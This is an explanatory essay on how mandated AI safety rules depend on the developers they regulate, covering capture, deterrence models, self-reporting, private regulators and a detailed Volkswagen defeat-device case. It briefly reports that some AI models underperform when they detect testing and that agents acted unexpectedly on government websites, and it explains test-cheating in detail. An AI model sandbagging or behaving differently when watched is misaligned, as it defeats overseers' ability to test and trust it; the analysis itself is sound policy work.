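# How mandated AI safety rules depend on the cooperation of the firms they regulate

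## What a mandated AI safety regime needs from the firms it regulates

A mandated AI safety regime is a set of legal safety duties for companies that build artificial intelligence, backed by penalties. Examples include the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 statute. Both put duties on frontier developers, the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models. These duties concern severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or acting outside the limits its developer set.

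A government that mandates AI safety rules depends on the companies that must obey them. The developer trains the model on computers it controls, employs most of the people who understand it, runs most of the tests and usually learns first when something has gone wrong. A food inspector can open a kitchen's refrigerator and look inside, but an AI inspector in a data centre would see racks of machines and would need the developer's staff to learn anything about the model running on them. Economists and political scientists have spent more than fifty years studying whether firms in other industries can use this kind of position to undermine the rules, and who is held responsible for the harm if they do.

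### What the state obtains from firms

Most basically, a mandated regime needs firms to disclose what their models can do and what they have already done. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an early-warning system for AI modelled on bank supervision, because the state can now see little of what developers do. Developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and tools they never mean to sell fall largely outside any formal regime. In the United States, Mehta would have the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation collect reports, but neither has a mandate to demand incident reports. Incidents therefore tend to become public when a company chooses to disclose them. In September 2026 OpenAI reviewed its own models' activity and disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision,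 had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. A week later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a subpoena to the company (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). He would not have known what to ask for if OpenAI had kept quiet and no victim had noticed.

The state also needs access to the models themselves. Access ranges from an ordinary user's interface to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mehta would count an hour of outside testing in full only if the tester had the weights, at 0.7 if the tester could retrain the model, at 0.4 with a more generous version of the ordinary interface, and at 0.2 with the ordinary interface alone. These figures are placeholders, not measurements, but under them 1,000 hours at the lowest level would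 count as 200. Outside evaluators, including national safety institutes, often get less access than a company's own testers. A firm can therefore allow a test but make it less informative by restricting access, and the regulator may have no way of telling by how much. Testers also need enough time with a model. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government 30 days with a model before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported.

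Regulators also need firms' test results and the records behind them, because frontier companies do much of their own safety testing. A reported score depends on choices such as which version of the model the testers used, what tools they gave it and how much effort they put into testing it. Some models also perform below their ability when they detect that they are being tested, which makes results hard to interpret even when the firm is honest. Without the underlying records, a regulator can either repeat the tests, which again requires access, or accept the company's summary.

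The regime also needs the firms' experts. In *Law Proofing the Future*, a legal article hostile to most new technology statutes, Dickinson (2026) cites the finding that agencies lack the expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies and so turn to experts in the regulated industry for guidance. Even when a firm refuses nothing, the regulator lacks an independent check if the specialists who could read a safety report critically are the ones who wrote it.

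Finally, the regime needs firms to act quickly in an emergency, because a late shutdown may achieve nothing, whereas a regulator can still make some use of late information. The developer has to carry out the immediate remedies on Mehta's list, such as cutting a system off from its network or revoking its access to tools. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recently called for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, which suggests that the state does not believe it has one.

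### Three ways to write a safety rule

How much harm these dependencies do depends on the kind of rule. A legislature can prescribe specific measures, such as requiring developers to keep model weights on machines with no internet connection. An inspector can check that without much help from the firm. But whoever drafts the rule relies on firms to know that the measure works, and has to rely on them again whenever the technology changes. Dickinson complains that agencies find such rules so slow and legally risky to revise that they often stop trying.

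The law can also require an outcome and leave the method to the firm, as a limit on exhaust emissions does. An AI version might forbid releasing a model that gives a novice a workable route to a nerve agent. Regulators can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a model breaks this rule, so they have to rely on a test instead, and whoever controls the test has considerable control over what the rule requires in practice.

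Management-based regulation requires a firm to write its own safety plan and follow it. Food-safety law has long worked this way, with processors identifying the hazards in their own production lines and documenting how they control them. In AI, SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Legislators use this type of regulation when they can neither specify the right precautions nor measure the result, which is mostly true of frontier AI. It depends more on the firm than other types do, because the firm chooses which hazards to address, sets the thresholds and keeps the records. The regulator can check whether the firm followed its plan, but judging whether the plan was any good is much harder.

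Mixed designs have the same problem. Mehta would tie prescribed controls to a risk score, C × A × R, where C is the computing power used in training, A is how autonomously the model acts and R is how widely other systems and users depend on it. A and R range from 0 to 1. A model with C at 100, A at 0.8 and R at 0.5 scores 40. If the developer reports R as 0.25 instead, the score halves and the required controls loosen. Mehta partly anticipates this by setting a minimum value of R for highly capable models, so that a sealed-off system never scores as harmless. But the developer still knows the true values better than anyone who might check them.

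### Capture, and what counts as proof of it

The classic account of how industries bend rules is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by the Chicago economist George Stigler. It argues that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and has it operated "primarily for its benefit". Industries want regulation because they can use the state's power to coerce. Stigler expected firms to seek control over the entry of rivals more than cash, because new entrants would share in a subsidy. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s for trucks, which competed with railroads mainly over short distances. Limits were looser where rail hauls were long, where farmers owned many trucks and where roads were good. These three variables accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The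 pattern fits the idea that railroads pressed for tight limits where trucks threatened them. But it is only a correlation, and states with good roads may have allowed heavier trucks because the roads could bear them.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though the idea now goes by that name. Capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones. Sam Peltzman, who built on Stigler's work, notes that costly requirements such as proof that a new drug is safe are easier for large firms to bear than for small ones, according to a summary in Conversable Economist (2022), an economics blog. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has a similar worry about AI and has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as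 a "moat" against competitors. A captured AI regime could thus be too soft on everyone, or strict in ways only the largest developers can afford.

Later work explains how firms could capture a regulator without openly buying a law. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models with three parties: a legislature, a regulator and a firm that knows something the other two do not. If the regulator discovers the secret and disclosure would cost the firm $10 million, the firm will give up to $10 million for silence, as a bribe or, more plausibly, as a good job later on. The legislature can reward the regulator more for honesty than the firm would for silence, or it can write cruder rules that depend less on the regulator's reports. The review concentrates on utilities, where the secret is usually a cost figure, and it is an open question how well its findings apply to AI safety. Engstrom (2013)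 describes theories of capture without payment, called "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry persuades its regulators to think as it does. A regulator who learned about AI from the firms' own specialists would be an obvious candidate for this kind of capture.

Capture is easy to suspect under such theories but hard to demonstrate. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that observers diagnose it far too readily. Their best example is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, to a railroad president. Olney advised him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railroads, though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would come to share the railroads'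 view as it aged. Generations of scholars have cited the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted capture.

Capture, as Carpenter restates it in ProMarket, occurs when regulation repeatedly favors what the regulated industry wants at the expense of the public interest. Showing capture therefore requires a standard for the public interest, repeated departures from it, and evidence that the industry caused them. Carpenter suggests taking the standard from statutes that Congress has passed. This works well when an agency fails to enforce a good law, but badly when industry has shaped the law itself. The second case may be more pressing for AI, because legislatures are still writing the first statutes.

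### Sabotage, and what resembles it

Sabotage is narrower than capture. It covers deliberate acts by a regulated firm that make an existing rule fail, such as hiding an incident, cheating on a test or stalling an inquiry. Lobbying, by contrast, leaves the decision with officials. The cut in the federal review window from 90 days to 30 counts as lobbying. According to a consultant cited by PPC Land (2026), Trump put off signing the stricter draft after pushback from industry. If that account is right, companies asked for a weaker order and got one without breaking any rule. Nor does a single episode amount to capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition.

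Honest error is harder to tell apart from sabotage, since a missing report looks the same whether the firm hid the incident or never noticed it. Telling them apart requires evidence of what people inside the company knew, and the company holds that evidence too. Similarly, a government agency that never acts on a warning may be captured, but it may also be short of staff or afraid of losing in court. McGarity and Wagner (2023), in *U.S. Agency Experts in Shackles*, found that politicians and courts constrain American agency experts in numerous ways, many of them invisible from outside.

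Excessive disclosure is hard to classify under these distinctions. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how participants in American rulemaking overwhelm agencies with material. Congress and the courts do not make participants filter what they submit, so sending too much is safer than sending too little, and eventually only well-informed insiders can follow the decision. A developer that answered a regulator's question with 50,000 pages of test logs might be obstructing the inquiry or might just be following cautious legal advice. Either way, disclosure duties inform the state only if someone on the public side can understand what firms submit.

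Even so, excluding firms from rulemaking would be unwise. They know the technology best, and rules written without them may require meaningless tests or safeguards that engineers have already abandoned. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in a statement printed in Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should come from democratic institutions, "informed by technical expertise" and broad input. Lehane speaks for an interested party, but people without his interest agree on the substance. Mehta would rotate technical staff from the labs through the government's emergency working groups and bar them from cases involving their own employer. Carpenter and Moss point to food, bank deposits and clean air as areas where regulation has worked despite special interests. Dickinson argues that because the state knows too little, it should rely on ordinary liability law instead. Courts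 can compel a company to hand over documents, but usually only after someone has been hurt and has sued. Expert help from firms therefore seems worth having to the extent that someone else can check it.

### Who takes the blame

Blame allocation is how courts and the public divide responsibility for a failed safety rule among the firm, the regulator, any outside auditor and the legislators who wrote the law. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that officeholders often care more about escaping blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Christopher Hood described in *The Blame Game* (2011) how officials can avoid blame. They can influence how a failure is presented afterwards, arrange beforehand for someone else to hold formal responsibility, or follow procedures so standard that nobody can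 fault them personally.

Hood's point about arranging responsibility beforehand applies to AI rules. A legislature that tells developers to write their own safety plans can say it has acted, and can blame the company if a plan fails. A regulator that leaves testing to a private body gives up some control, but also some of the blame if the testing fails. Both choices may have good technical reasons, so their political convenience alone doesn't show why officials made them. Still, officials may prefer an arrangement that leaves them dependent on firms because it protects them from blame. Accusations of capture also shift blame. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, one commentator quoted by Carpenter and Moss called the federal drilling regulator a "rubber stamp for BP", which blamed the agency as well as the company.

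### The voluntary alternative: the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which speaks for the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and see that problems get fixed. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), opens by making every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and allows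 that lawmakers might later turn the steps into law.

These four controls are sensible on paper, and a mandated regime might well contain them, but the Accord gives the state no role. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and none of the commitments gives the government facts, access or test results. The Accord names no common auditor and no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves. It also has no formal enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called the pact "morally binding". A company that ignores it faces bad publicity and perhaps the president's irritation, but can't be taken to court as it could for ignoring a subpoena like the one Bonta issued a day after the signing.

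Federal arrangements for reviewing models before release are voluntary too, and for a time they were not public. On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework behind his June order, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The Accord at least has a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting with the signatories on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. On that schedule an auditor could start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the end of January.

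## When firms gain by complying, stalling or cheating

A company subject to a safety rule can comply, or it can break the rule and hope that nobody finds out. Economists usually treat this as a comparison of costs, an approach that goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Let c be the cost of complying, p the probability that the regulator detects a violation, and F the fine. A firm that cares only about money complies if

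c ≤ pF

The product pF is the expected fine, the average the firm would pay per violation if it broke the rule many times under the same conditions. A small chance of a large fine can therefore deter a firm as much as a large chance of a small one.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of $40 billion and would have to spend $50 million to meet a safety duty. A single fine of $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation, would not deter this firm even if it were certain to be caught, because breaking the rule would still leave it $49 million better off. A fine of 3% of turnover, the rate in the EU's AI Act for developers of general-purpose models, would be $1.2 billion. That would deter the firm if p, the probability of being caught, exceeded 50/1,200, or about 4.2%.

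So far p has been a fixed number, but an AI developer can change it, because it holds the logs, the test results and the model. Suppose the regulator would detect a violation 20% of the time if the firm handed over everything the law asks for. With a statutory fine of $1.2 billion, the expected fine is $240 million, which is more than the $50 million the firm would save by cheating, so it complies. Now suppose the firm can cut p to 2% by leaving incidents out of its reports and giving outside testers only the most basic access. The expected fine falls to $24 million, so the firm would gain $26 million by cheating, even though the statutory fine has not changed.

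The legislature could raise the fine, which at a detection rate of 2% would have to reach $2.5 billion, or 6.25% of turnover. The legislature could also punish withholding separately. If the regulator catches withholding with probability q and the penalty for it is W, the firm compares c with pF + qW. If q is 20%, then 50 ≤ 24 + 0.2W (in millions of dollars), so W must be at least $130 million.

That figure applies to a firm that is still deciding whether to comply. A firm that has already released a model without the required test can only choose whether to hide the violation. Hiding it lowers the expected fine by $216 million, and at the same 20% detection rate it would take a withholding penalty of $1.08 billion to cancel that gain. A much smaller penalty might be enough if investigators who found a gap in the records could work out what was missing and so uncover the original violation,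 because p would then be back at 20% or more and the ordinary fine would deter again.

The longer a firm stalls, the more it saves in compliance costs. Suppose the duty costs $50 million a year, p is 20% and the fine is still a single payment of $1.2 billion. A firm that drags out an inquiry for five years saves $250 million, slightly more than the expected fine of $240 million. A firm can therefore profit from delay even if the regulator eventually wins, unless fines grow with each year of violation.

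### What the inequality leaves out

Real companies risk more than a fine, because a scandal can also drive away customers, investors and staff. This has the same effect as raising F. But fear of a scandal can encourage firms to withhold damaging information as well as to comply.

If each breach counts separately, fines for repeated violations can add up to the cost of complying. The hypothetical firm would reach that point after 50 fines of $1 million, which would take 50 breaches if the regulator caught every one and 250 if it caught 20%. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998), a survey of the economic theory, treats as separate topics repeat offenders, regulators' mistakes, and the relationship between a company and the people who act for it. Mistakes weaken deterrence because a firm that might be fined even if it complies has less to gain from complying. If the regulator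 wrongly fined compliant firms 2% of the time, p in the example would have to exceed about 6.2% instead of 4.2%.

The inequality also treats the company as a single decision-maker. Shareholders can bear a fine but not a manager's prison sentence, so criminal liability may deter a manager whom a corporate fine would not. Employees who object can raise p without an inspector, by refusing to alter a record or by taking it to the authorities. Angelucci and Han examine whether the law should reduce sanctions when employees report their own misconduct. They note that reporting schemes for companies often protect the staff involved as well, whereas schemes for employees are rare and have no systematic approach to the company's sanction. The law thus does more to encourage companies to confess than to encourage their employees to do so.

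### Discounts for firms that report themselves

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) extends the standard model of law enforcement to let offenders report their own violations. The authority saves the money it would have spent detecting those violations, and offenders who report benefit from facing a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

In the worked example, a firm that has broken the rule and stays silent expects to pay $240 million, so it would do better to confess for any smaller penalty, say $235 million. Reducing the $1.2 billion penalty this much barely weakens deterrence, because the firm still pays about what it would have expected to pay by staying silent, and far more than the $50 million that compliance would have cost.

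The scheme fails if the firm can cut p to 2%. Silence then costs it only $24 million on average, so it will confess only if the penalty for confessing is lower than that, but any penalty below $50 million makes the violation profitable. More generally, the penalty for a firm that confesses has to lie between c and pF. This is possible only if pF is larger than c, which is also the condition for deterrence without any discount. Self-reporting can therefore make a working regime cheaper to run, but it can't make a regime work if firms are able to hide violations.

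The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy reduces penalties for companies that agree to monitor their own compliance systematically and disclose the violations they find. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that volunteered violations and committed to policing themselves later improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted enforcement resources away from these firms, and the improvement suggests that the firms deserved the reduced scrutiny.

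An earlier working paper on the same program, also titled *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), reports more qualified results. It covers facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, and one of its measures is how often abnormal events released toxic pollution. These events became less common on average at facilities that promised to police themselves, but the evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of those facilities, which the paper calls an "inspection holiday". Facilities with a history of problems did not improve significantly, and regulators did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of them.

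Toffel and Short explain the result with signaling theory, which holds that a gesture identifies a trustworthy firm only if an untrustworthy one would have to give up too much to imitate it. Firms give up almost nothing by signing a code of conduct but more by admitting a violation, so the admission is better evidence that a firm is trustworthy. They also reviewed earlier research and found that most studies showed little connection between self-regulation and measurable improvement. In some cases, performance fell after firms adopted self-regulation.

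How far this carries over to AI is uncertain. An inspector can look up a factory's compliance history and pollution figures, but frontier developers have hardly any history under mandated rules. If a regulator paused inspections for all of them because they had reported something, it could not yet tell which of them deserved the pause. The firms in the program also chose to come forward, so the finding about them does not imply that a mandatory reporting rule would improve every firm.

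### Escalating sanctions and a third party at the table

A fixed fine punishes a firm that made an honest mistake as severely as one that planned to cheat. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should begin with persuasion and escalate only when a firm fails to cooperate. They pictured a pyramid with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, license suspension and finally license revocation. The regulator returns to milder measures when the firm reforms, and most cases should never go beyond persuasion.

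Persuasion takes few resources, and punishing a firm that meant well can destroy its willingness to cooperate. But firms that consider only costs can exploit a regulator that has no other tool. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted regulators to have severe sanctions, and several milder ones to use before them, because a regulator that can only revoke a license will hardly ever do so, and firms know this.

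Research on self-policing firms supports the idea that the lower levels of enforcement need the regulator's backing. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that Short studied hundreds of industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act and found that monitoring did more than warnings to make firms' promises of self-regulation meaningful. Escalation also requires the regulator to see how a firm responds to each step. A developer that hides its second violation will appear to have reformed, and the regulator will relax when it should be escalating.

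The arrangement gives officials a lot of discretion over firms they meet year after year, which makes capture easier. As a remedy, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism, which makes a public-interest group a formal third party. The group would have access to all the information the regulator has, a seat in negotiations between regulator and firm, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute. A firm that wanted to buy the regulator's silence, as in the capture model Dal Bó reviews, would then have to buy the group's too.

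One objection to tripartism is that firms can capture a group as well as an agency. Ayres and Braithwaite thought competition would help, because rival groups could contest the role if the current one became too lenient. For AI, sharing the regulator's files is also a security risk, because they might describe how to get a model to help with a biological weapon, and every additional reader could leak them. Tripartism protects the public mainly against a regulator that knows about a violation and does nothing. The group's access to the regulator's files won't help if the developer never told the regulator about the violation.

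### How a weak rule can lower safety

The deterrence inequality describes one firm and one rule, but AI products often pass through several companies. For example, a developer trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for medical screening or legal research. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when the law sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.

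In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The law announces its minimums, and the two companies agree on how to divide their revenue. The developer then brings the model to safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. Revenue is r times the final safety level, so customers pay more for a safer product. If δ is the developer's share, the two payoffs are

Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

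The squared terms are the costs of safety work, and c₀ and c₁ set how steeply those costs rise. Each company picks the level of safety work that is best for itself, and the developer anticipates the specialist's response.

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the two companies split the revenue equally, then without regulation the developer brings the model to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25. The product ends at 0.50 and each company earns 0.1875.

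Now suppose the law requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the product reached without the law. The developer can then skip safety work entirely, because the specialist must reach 0.49 to stay in business and still makes a tiny profit by doing so. The product's safety falls to 0.49, and the developer's payoff rises to 0.245. Without the law, skipping the work would have left the product at 0.25 and the developer with a payoff of only 0.125, so the developer had no reason to skip it.

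The loss in this example is small, but it can be much larger with the same equal split. A minimum of 0.38 would lower the product's safety level from 0.50 to 0.38. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer earns more by returning to its old level of effort, and the loss disappears. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain for the split that maximizes their combined payoff, a minimum of 0.49 still produces a safety level of 0.49. The developer's share rises to almost 88%, and the specialist earns nothing.

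They also prove that, with costs of this form, some minimum just below the unregulated level backfires for any revenue split that gives both companies a share. A minimum is "weak" if it requires less than the companies would have delivered without regulation. A minimum at or above that level can't backfire in the model. In simulations that add the product's performance as a second quality, the effect appears again when the specialist bears most of the burden and the minimum is just below the unregulated level.

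Rules on both companies can do much better. If the law requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, the product ends at 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than either earned without regulation. A promise between the companies would not achieve this. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist could earn 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75, which would leave the developer with 0.125. The law makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms ask for regulation. Stigler argued that firms seek regulation for protection from rivals. Either motive could lead a firm to speak in favor of regulation, so such speech alone is poor evidence of capture.

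The backfiring result counts most against laws that regulate only the uses of AI. SB 53 places its duties on frontier developers, the companies that would otherwise be free to cut their effort. But the model also assumes that companies always obey the minimum, so pF is always greater than c and nobody can lower p. It also assumes that customers can see safety and will pay for it. That may be reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it is doubtful for an AI system that could help a stranger build a weapon, because the harm would fall mostly on people who never bought anything.

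### Paying private regulators for vigilance

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019 that governments set safety targets for AI companies and require them to hire licensed private regulators, who would compete to find better ways of checking the companies. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han asked how a government should pay such regulators. One option is a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Another, which they call a vigilant incentive, is to pay every regulator but take the money back from any that miss an unsafe company.

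In the model, a private regulator can be thorough or lax. Being thorough costs 1 unit and gives a 60% chance of detecting an unsafe company, while a lax regulator never detects one. AI companies are racing to market, and skipping safety work makes them faster but risks a disaster that would make them lose the prize. If a regulator catches an unsafe company, it slows that company to half the speed of a safe one. Companies see how thorough their regulator is before they decide how to behave, so they can choose to be safe only when the regulator is thorough. Regulators and companies then gradually copy whichever of their peers do best.

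The table applies the model's formulas to a government payment of 1.2 units. Each figure is what a private regulator earns.

| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant pay, thorough regulator | Vigilant pay, lax regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough regulator | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

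The bottom row matters most. Under the bounty, a thorough regulator deters companies from being unsafe, so it has no violations to catch and loses 1 unit however large the bounty is. Regulators then become lax, and companies become unsafe again. Under vigilant pay, a regulator keeps its fee only if it is thorough, so any payment above 1 unit makes thoroughness the better choice.

Vigilant pay has two weaknesses even within the model. If companies become reliably safe, a lax regulator earns the most, 1.20, because it has no unsafe behavior to miss. Some regulators then relax, and unsafe behavior returns. The middle row shows the second weakness. When companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, even a thorough regulator usually loses its fee, because the formula pays only if the regulator catches two unsafe rivals at once, which happens 36% of the time. Regulators therefore give up on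 companies they can't deter.

Bova and colleagues see this partly as an advantage. They compare the market with a government regulator that is always thorough and has the same 60% detection rate. In their model, the government regulator is better at stopping unsafe behavior that is bad for society, but it does worse overall because it also slows companies whose risks are worth taking.

This preference for the market depends heavily on how the model measures society's welfare. In the basic version, welfare is the sum of the AI companies' payoffs, so harm to the public doesn't count. When Bova and colleagues add large harms to outsiders, they find that excessive regulation matters much less and that higher payments and higher detection rates become worthwhile. That version seems more relevant to severe risks such as biological weapons, and it weakens the case for a regulator that gives up.

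Vigilant pay also needs someone to discover what the private regulator missed, or the government won't know when to take the money back. Bova and colleagues accept that this requires a government able to monitor AI companies independently. The government therefore still depends on firms for information, now to check the private regulators, although the private market was supposed to ease that dependence. Bova and colleagues also discuss regulatory capture but leave it out of their model. They warn that if companies can reward regulators for approving their systems, the result may be worse than no regulation, because it could hide the need for action. They also expect companies to pay more to regulators likely to judge them favorably, a risk that depends on who pays the auditor.

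A company in this model can be unsafe, but it can't lower the 60% by hiding evidence from a thorough regulator. If it could, vigilant pay would fine the regulator for the company's concealment. That might be fair if the regulator had been careless, but a careful one would be blamed for being deceived, and good firms might stay out of the business.

Neither model shows how often real companies cheat or how large a penalty would stop them, because the researchers chose parameters that make the incentives visible and did not estimate those parameters from company data. How much a real company could lower its odds of detection depends on its engineers, its records and who has access to them.

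## Volkswagen's emissions software: cheating the official test

Starting with its 2009 models, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized the official pollution test. During the test, the cars kept within the legal limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that form smog and damage the lungs. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the limit. The software lowered p, the probability of detection. The details are public because Volkswagen admitted them when it pleaded guilty in 2017.

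### A test that everyone could predict

A carmaker can't sell a new model in the United States without a certificate from the EPA, and in California it also needs the approval of the state's Air Resources Board. It applies every model year and submits its results from the Federal Test Procedure. In this test, a technician drives the car through a fixed schedule of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still, and instruments analyze the exhaust. The limit for Volkswagen's cars was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or about 0.04 grams per kilometer.

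The EPA publishes the driving schedule so that manufacturers know what they have to pass, so Volkswagen's engineers also knew what to look for. In the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers had programmed the cars to recognize the schedule. If a drive matched it, the car ran its emission controls at full strength, and otherwise it ran them much more weakly. Carmakers had to describe and justify any device that changed how the controls worked, but Volkswagen left this one out of its applications. American law calls such software a defeat device, and the EPA does not certify cars that have one.

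Volkswagen cheated for commercial reasons. Supervisors had realized that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new American limit and attract enough buyers. In the larger 3-liter engines, which Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi developed, the software reduced the use of AdBlue, a urea solution that removes NOx from the exhaust. This allowed a smaller tank, which left more room in the trunk, and let drivers go longer between services. These advantages are part of c in the deterrence inequality, because Volkswagen would have had to give them up to comply.

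Some engineers objected to the software in 2006 and took the matter to the head of their department. He told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. Six years later, parts began to fail on customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two supervisors, who both told them to destroy the document they had used in the explanation. The engineers then made the software better at detecting tests by having it check the angle of the steering wheel, because nobody turns the wheel during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version during routine maintenance on cars it had already sold, and told customers and regulators that the update was meant to improve the vehicles.

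Europe's equivalent of certification, called type-approval, used a different laboratory schedule that was just as predictable. After the scandal, a European Parliament committee found that a manufacturer could apply to any of 28 national authorities and generally chose and paid the company that supervised the tests (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017, *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*). Authorities also relied on tests in the manufacturers' own laboratories, and American aviation regulators took this kind of delegation further with Boeing. No authority ran any test for type-approval except the standard one.

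### How researchers found the gap

The discovery began with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit. European scientists had found that diesel cars on the road exceeded EU limits by an average of four to seven times, and the ICCT wanted to know whether cars built for the stricter American limits did better. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), who carried out the road tests, the ICCT hoped to show European legislators that low diesel emissions were feasible.

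The ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University, whose results appear in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). The team put portable exhaust-sampling equipment in three vehicles and drove them on highways, city streets and mountain roads around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. It also drove one of them nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State. Before choosing the vehicles, the team checked them for fault codes and found none.

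Two of the three vehicles were Volkswagens, a 2012 Jetta and a 2013 Passat according to the trade report *US EPA issues Volkswagen with a warning*. One emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit on the five set routes, and the other 5 to 20 times. The third, from another manufacturer, stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The team then ran the official test on the two Volkswagens at the Air Resources Board's laboratory, where the cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometer, about half and just over a third of the limit.

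These results showed a gap but not its cause, which could have been innocent. One of the Volkswagens averaged six times the limit on the long trip but met it on flat stretches in cruise control, so hills and driving style might have explained the excess. The other emitted more NOx while its soot filter was cleaning itself, and the team speculated about a chemical reason. Thompson and colleagues also warned that three vehicles were too few to draw conclusions about diesels in general.

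### Eighteen months of explanations

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. Like the firm in the previous section, the company could no longer choose whether the cars it had already sold complied, only whether to hide the violation. It could have stopped selling new diesel cars with the software, but it kept selling them into 2015. In April 2014, a task force briefed a supervisor on the fines per vehicle that Volkswagen might face if regulators found the software. Senior employees decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate.

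The Air Resources Board ran its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions. In October 2014 Volkswagen's staff blamed driving patterns and technical problems, explanations they knew were false. The company also offered repairs, and Thiruvengadam dates the notice of a voluntary recall to December. Volkswagen cheated on the test, withheld information and stalled the inquiry, and this was undoubtedly sabotage. But the proof came from the company's own records and admissions, because the road measurements alone could not have established it.

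The board asked Audi about the 3-liter engines as well. In January 2015 it refused to approve the 2016 models until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. On 24 March Audi's employees said in a presentation that the engines did not. The board accepted Audi's word and approved the cars the next day, even though it already suspected another part of the company.

The inquiry ended after regulators threatened to refuse certificates for Volkswagen's 2016 models. The threat gave the company a reason to stop delaying, but the truth came out only because an employee disobeyed instructions. In August, supervisors approved a script for a meeting with the Air Resources Board that would seek approval for the cars while keeping the defeat device secret. At the meeting on 19 August, the employee revealed that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer. On 3 September,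 a supervisor admitted to the defeat device but pretended that he had not known about it before.

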